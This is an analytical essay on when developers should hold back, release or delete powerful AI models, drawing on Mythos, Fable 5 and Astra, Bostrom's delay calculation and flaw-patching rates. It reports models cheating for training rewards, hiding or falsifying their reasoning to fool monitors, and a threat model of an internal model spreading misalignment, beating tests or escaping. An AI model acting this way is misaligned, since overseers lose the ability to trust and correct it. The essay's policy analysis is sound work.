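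Davidson and colleagues propose sharing access with several groups, which can be much more limited than releasing a model to everyone. For instance, a legislature's security staff could use a hacking model through a controlled service to check the government's systems without receiving the weights. A court or an opposition party's experts could read the logs. Giving these people access would add some risk of misuse, but far less than ten separate copies would, and a president or chief executive could no longer be sure that nobody else understood what the model could do.

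## What holding back costs and when to end it

Giving a legislature or a court controlled access to a held-back model still leaves nearly everyone else without it. Hospitals and laboratories can't use it, and the public learns little about what the best AI can do. Holding a model back for a few weeks does little harm, but the harm grows with time, and some researchers doubt that a long hold makes people safer at all.

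### Why a long hold can make things worse

In January 2025 METR argued that developers should stop treating AI models like ordinary consumer products. A car maker crash-tests a car before selling it because the main danger is to the people who will ride in it. A capable AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so testing it just before release is too late. METR wanted developers to test earlier, forecast their next model's abilities, and avoid training any model they could not protect.

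METR also argued that companies should tell the public about AI abilities even when the public cannot use them. People who know that a company's image generator can produce a convincing photograph of any scene can be suspicious of such photographs. If the company keeps this secret, anyone who misuses the generator will fool people more easily.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, goes further and argues that the delay itself can do harm. It is mainly worried about a misaligned AI, or a small group using one, taking control of the world. It expects the damage to happen in this order:

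1. A company finishes a model and uses it to automate its own AI research, while the public has only an older model.
2. The internal model helps build a more capable successor.
3. If the internal model is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, it can pass this on to the successor.
4. The company tests the successor before release, but by then the successor may be able to pass the tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to delay it, or escape.

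The essay argues that a delay before public release comes at the wrong point, because the company has already let the internal model shape its successor. The delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has seen. Officials and voters then have less time to react, and outsiders cannot use the best models for safety research. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows its internal use and development. If a model could nearly automate AI research, the essay recommends that the company release it publicly before using it for that research.

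The gap is real, since METR could measure the recent speedup at Anthropic only because the company showed it unreleased models. The later steps are much more speculative, and the essay illustrates them with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. The essay calls its recommendation tentative.

The essay also claims that limited access, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public release. This claim seems too strong for cyber defence, since Glasswing's repairs to shared software reach everyone who uses it. The claim is more convincing for public awareness, because a few dozen companies under confidentiality rules cannot show everyone else what a model is like.

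Laws such as California's SB 53 can widen the gap too, the essay warns, because they attach some duties only to release.

### Why a release can be harder to correct

A developer can end a hold at any time, but it cannot always undo a release. Even if it kept the weights private and can shut down its public service, it cannot recover the attack code that users have obtained or the answers that rivals have collected to train their own models. This favours waiting when the developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, provided the wait itself does little harm.

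A public release also reaches the few people who want to do serious harm. If 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them wants to cause a catastrophe, the safeguards have to stop every attempt by 100 determined attackers, possibly for years.

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts part of this. It argues that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and probably does harm in the long run because society learns to defend itself through gradual releases. It also concedes that a public model can speed up AI research at other companies, and that this is plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Developers might reduce this effect by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

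The essay even describes a version of the opposite strategy that might work, in which a developer keeps its public models permanently well behind its internal ones so that defenders with special access always have an advantage. The developer would give up a great deal of revenue and have to stay disciplined for years. If it relented, the public would face a sudden jump in AI ability without having adapted to the steps in between.

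Much of the disagreement comes from people worrying about different dangers. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with a pathogen has good reason to want the model kept inside the company, while someone who mainly fears the company or the model itself has good reason to want outsiders to see it. A developer could address both fears by withholding the model from the public and sharply limiting its own use, but this is the most expensive choice for the developer. OpenAI did some of this when it paused part of its internal work with Astra. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to make its staff more productive while withholding it from the public.

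### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating

People inside the two companies are having a similar argument, according to the Axios report that Mills published on 24 November 2026. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others think the companies should stop training new models. A compromise would keep the models internal but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

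The sources worry partly because training rewards models for high scores, and more capable models get better at earning those scores by cheating. They also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, this is nearly as strong an argument against using a model internally as against releasing it, since a company that keeps a model in-house relies on the same monitoring. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers give this warning about the compromise too.

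OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither answer settles whether some models should never be released. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, an article on a small technology site, that neither company has announced any plan to stop releasing models to the public.

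It is harder to judge how far to trust the report, because its sources are anonymous. Readers cannot tell how many of them work at each company, how senior they are or how many favour each option. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also notes that the report includes no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits ahead of safety.

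Still, more than two dozen sources are far better than one or two, and employees who could lose their jobs have an obvious reason to stay anonymous. Some of what they say fits the public record, including OpenAI's own finding that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. But no published test supports the claim that some models are impossible to control. The report is therefore good evidence that staff are having this debate, but weaker evidence about the models. Representative Casar said that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Sworn testimony, with legal protection for witnesses, would let lawmakers question them about the details.

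### Getting the benefits without release

A developer can share much of what a held-back model produces without letting anyone else use the model. The simplest way is to publish the results, and the clearest examples so far come from mathematics.

"OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that many of the papers came with proofs a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to check those by reading them, which could take years because there are so many.

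In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

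A Lean check confirms that each step follows from the ones before. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts must also confirm that the code states the right problem and that the proof does not rely on hidden assumptions. One day after the release, two organisations that support work in Lean certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

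The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a much broader version, which the joint statement does not certify. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

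The case is close to ideal for a held-back model because the answer was extremely hard to find, but people could check it by machine without trusting either Claude or Anthropic. Publishing it is also compatible with strict security. The files total about 239 million bytes, which would take roughly 29 hours to send at the earlier example's outbound limit of 0.2 GB a day. Nobody could read 17 million lines to make sure they contained nothing harmful, so checking an inert copy was a sensible precaution that other recipients of a held-back model's work could adopt.

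Few useful problems have answers that a machine can check in a day. If the model proposed a new drug, researchers would still have to make it, test it for safety and run trials on patients. The developer could publish the proposal without releasing the model, but this would save only the time spent on discovery. Some results are also too dangerous to publish, such as a working attack on unpatched software.

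Publishing results leaves the choice of questions to the developer. The developer could instead accept questions from outside, run the model itself and have experts check each answer before sending it back. A children's hospital could then ask about a rare disease that no AI company would have thought to study. Checking would limit the number of answers, however. If each takes two hours to check, 20 experts working full time can handle about 400 questions a week, while a public service can answer millions. Somebody would also have to decide whose questions came first, a task that would suit the neutral third party Shevlane proposes well.

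Narrow products reach more people. Claude Security gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs from Mythos without letting them instruct the model freely. The same approach could work for checking engineering designs or translating old programs into modern languages. But a narrow product is only as safe as its limits, and customers usually want those limits loosened. Each product also takes time to build, so companies will probably start with the customers who can pay most.

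Together these methods could deliver a good share of a held-back model's benefits, particularly in science. They do little to raise public awareness, because someone who reads a proof or installs a fix learns almost nothing about how the model behaves. A company that relies on these methods should also publish what the model can do and how it failed in testing. The methods also do nothing to limit the danger from the company's own use of the model.

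### What waiting could cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to quantify the harm of delaying superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any model companies are holding back now. The paper asks when people alive today should want someone to launch it. It compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will die eventually.

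His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and disease, and everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of disaster, launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

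That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for online discussion opens by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The choice is also rarely between now and never. Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the risk every year. People should then keep waiting as long as another year of research improves their chances by more than the deaths during that year reduce them. In his basic model the best wait, in years, is

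t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk if the launch happened today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r measures how quickly research reduces the risk. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk remaining at launch |
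|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits come at intermediate research speeds, because slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research is soon finished. Under the model, the best choice in the top row is to launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because research is too slow to justify the additional deaths from ordinary causes during a longer wait.

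Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He expects very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast gains for perhaps a year, and slower gains after that. He therefore sums up the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

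This argument supports holding back a finished model only for a limited time, and only if the developer uses that time for safety research. It conflicts less with *Beware delaying public deployment* than it might seem to. Bostrom imagines researchers testing the system in a constrained environment, while the essay mainly warns about a system already helping to build its successor. A short hold, with internal use limited mostly to safety work, would partly satisfy both.

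### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this alarming from a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If those people count, human extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, and a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long wait. Bostrom states the restriction openly, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he replies that he would not endorse the view that only living people count by itself, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

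Besides a long and pleasant life, most people want their children to survive and the world to continue. Haggstrom doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. The calculation can also justify things that hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom notes that the risk could be read as the share of humanity that dies. The simple version would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years.

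Haggstrom's strongest complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A poll in one country is a poor guide to world opinion, but it suggests that most people would prefer to wait.

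Other critics in the online discussion point out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the system, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile.

These objections are enough to reject the calculation as a guide to how much risk of extinction to accept, but not to reject the idea that delay has victims. That idea applies only weakly to the models of 2026. About 10.7 million people died during the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of a comparable public model, but it would be absurd to blame the hold for more than a tiny fraction of those deaths. The model could not cure ageing, and no software could have saved most of the people who died. A hold will do more harm as models become more useful in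 medicine, unless developers use the models for medical work while holding them back.

### How much time a hold buys

Holding back a model that finds software flaws gives defenders a head start, which ends when somebody releases a comparable model with downloadable weights. Models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about four months overall and by an estimated four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *Beyond the Binary* also described a gap of a few months.

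Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every 90 days. After t days they will have fixed 1 − 2^(−t/90) of the flaws, which is about 60% after 120 days and 80% after 210.

The real rate may be much slower. Anthropic's records of open-source software listed 1,499 reported flaws as unfixed on 22 May and showed at most 532 further fixes by 2 November. Even if all of those fixes were for flaws on the May list, repairing half the list at that pace would take about 260 days. The last column of the table uses this figure, which may be too pessimistic because Anthropic misses some fixes.

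| Length of hold | Fixed if half takes 90 days | Fixed if half takes 260 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 38% | 15% |
| 120 days | 60% | 27% |
| 210 days | 80% | 43% |
| 365 days | 94% | 62% |

At the faster rate, extending the hold from day 120 to day 210 raises the share of flaws fixed by 20 percentage points, and the next three months would add only ten. At the slower rate, most known flaws are still open when an open-weight model catches up. In that case, speeding up repairs would help more than extending the hold. If defenders halved the repair time from 260 days to 130, they would fix 47% of the flaws in 120 days, slightly more than they would fix in 210 days at the old pace.

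Both columns count only the flaws that defenders know about, and they count a flaw as fixed before users have installed the repair.

The arithmetic does not apply to biology, because nobody can patch the human body. Delaying release helps there only if people use the time to build other defences, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and many of these take years. But *Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that refusals will work better in biology because they hinder fewer defenders. A developer could therefore release a model's general abilities and keep its dangerous biology abilities behind strict safeguards for much longer.

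Withholding a dangerous ability does little to prevent misuse once an open-weight model has the same ability. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive partly because it expires when a competitor catches up. But developers should compare the models on the particular ability, because a rival model that matches theirs on general tests may be far worse at turning a flaw into a working attack.

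### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows how a hold can end. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public 63 days later, on 9 June. By then, its staff had been using a model of this class for 105 days.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself. Its successor was Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it developed the Fable models to make Mythos-level abilities more widely available, with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. This was a good compromise, since most people who wanted the model's help with writing or programming had no use for its skill at attacking computers.

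The pairing worked less well as a test of the safeguards. Anthropic had to build a better filter after the release instead of before it, whether or not the jailbreak behind the June export order was serious.

By autumn, a cheaper public model had similar abilities. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 81.3% when Anthropic turned its safeguards off. On that measure, only safeguards kept the public from using an ability that Anthropic had recently reserved for vetted organisations. A developer should therefore review its reasons for holding back a model each time it releases another one, and not only when it considers the held model.

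Release works better as a procedure than as a single decision. One version, which draws on these events, would go as follows:

1. On the day the hold begins, the developer writes down the danger, the evidence that would end the hold, who decides, and a date for review within 90 days.
2. It restricts its own use of the model to purposes that justify the risk, and publishes an outline of what the model can do.
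3. It gives defenders early access, measures how fast they repair what they find, and builds safeguards for a public version.
4. Outside testers attack those safeguards for an agreed time, with permission to publish whether they succeeded.
5. The developer opens a public service in stages, keeps the weights, and prepares in advance to withdraw a single ability without shutting down everything.

The review date matters because a hold can easily continue by default. Bostrom describes how people can decide "not today" each time a date arrives, as a swimmer does at the edge of cold water. A good rule would let the hold continue past the review date only if the developer published its reasons and an outside assessor had seen the evidence. This would be better than automatic release, which would be reckless because the danger might have grown.

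### Grounds for release, holding or deletion

A developer that reaches the review date has three choices. The table suggests what should justify each of them.

| Decision | Good grounds | Poor grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Outside testers could not defeat the safeguards, or defenders have repaired most of the serious flaws, or the same dangerous ability is already freely available; the model also behaves reliably | A rival's announcement, a need for revenue, or tests that the model recognised |
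| Continue holding | A named danger remains, the hold is measurably reducing it, and the developer limits its own use as well | General unease, or the advantage of having a model that competitors lack |
| Delete | The developer cannot secure or control the model, or no longer has a use for it that justifies the risk of theft | A wish to get rid of embarrassing evidence |

The claim that an ability is already freely available elsewhere is the easiest of these grounds to abuse, for the same reason that OpenAI's rival clause is open to abuse. The developer should have to show that the other model can do the same dangerous things in practice and that nobody can withdraw it. A rival's closed service would not qualify, because its owner could still fix it or shut it down.

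The availability of similar models elsewhere also doesn't change how a model itself behaves, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Giving that model access to a customer's files would have been no safer if similar models had already been on the market.

Holding back a model is hardest to justify when the model is not getting safer. If testers have made no progress for several reviews, the developer is accepting the risk of theft and internal misuse without reducing any other risk. It could switch the model off and store it offline, in few copies, until better methods exist. Faisal reports that OpenAI deactivated the internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Deactivation preserves evidence for investigators, but the stored file could still be stolen.

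Deletion removes that remaining danger if the developer finds every copy, including backups and earlier versions from training. The developer should wait until any investigation is over, and an outside assessor should confirm the deletion. Developers will rarely want to delete their best model. Asking them to is much easier a year later, when a newer model does the same work and keeping the old one mostly adds a risk of theft.
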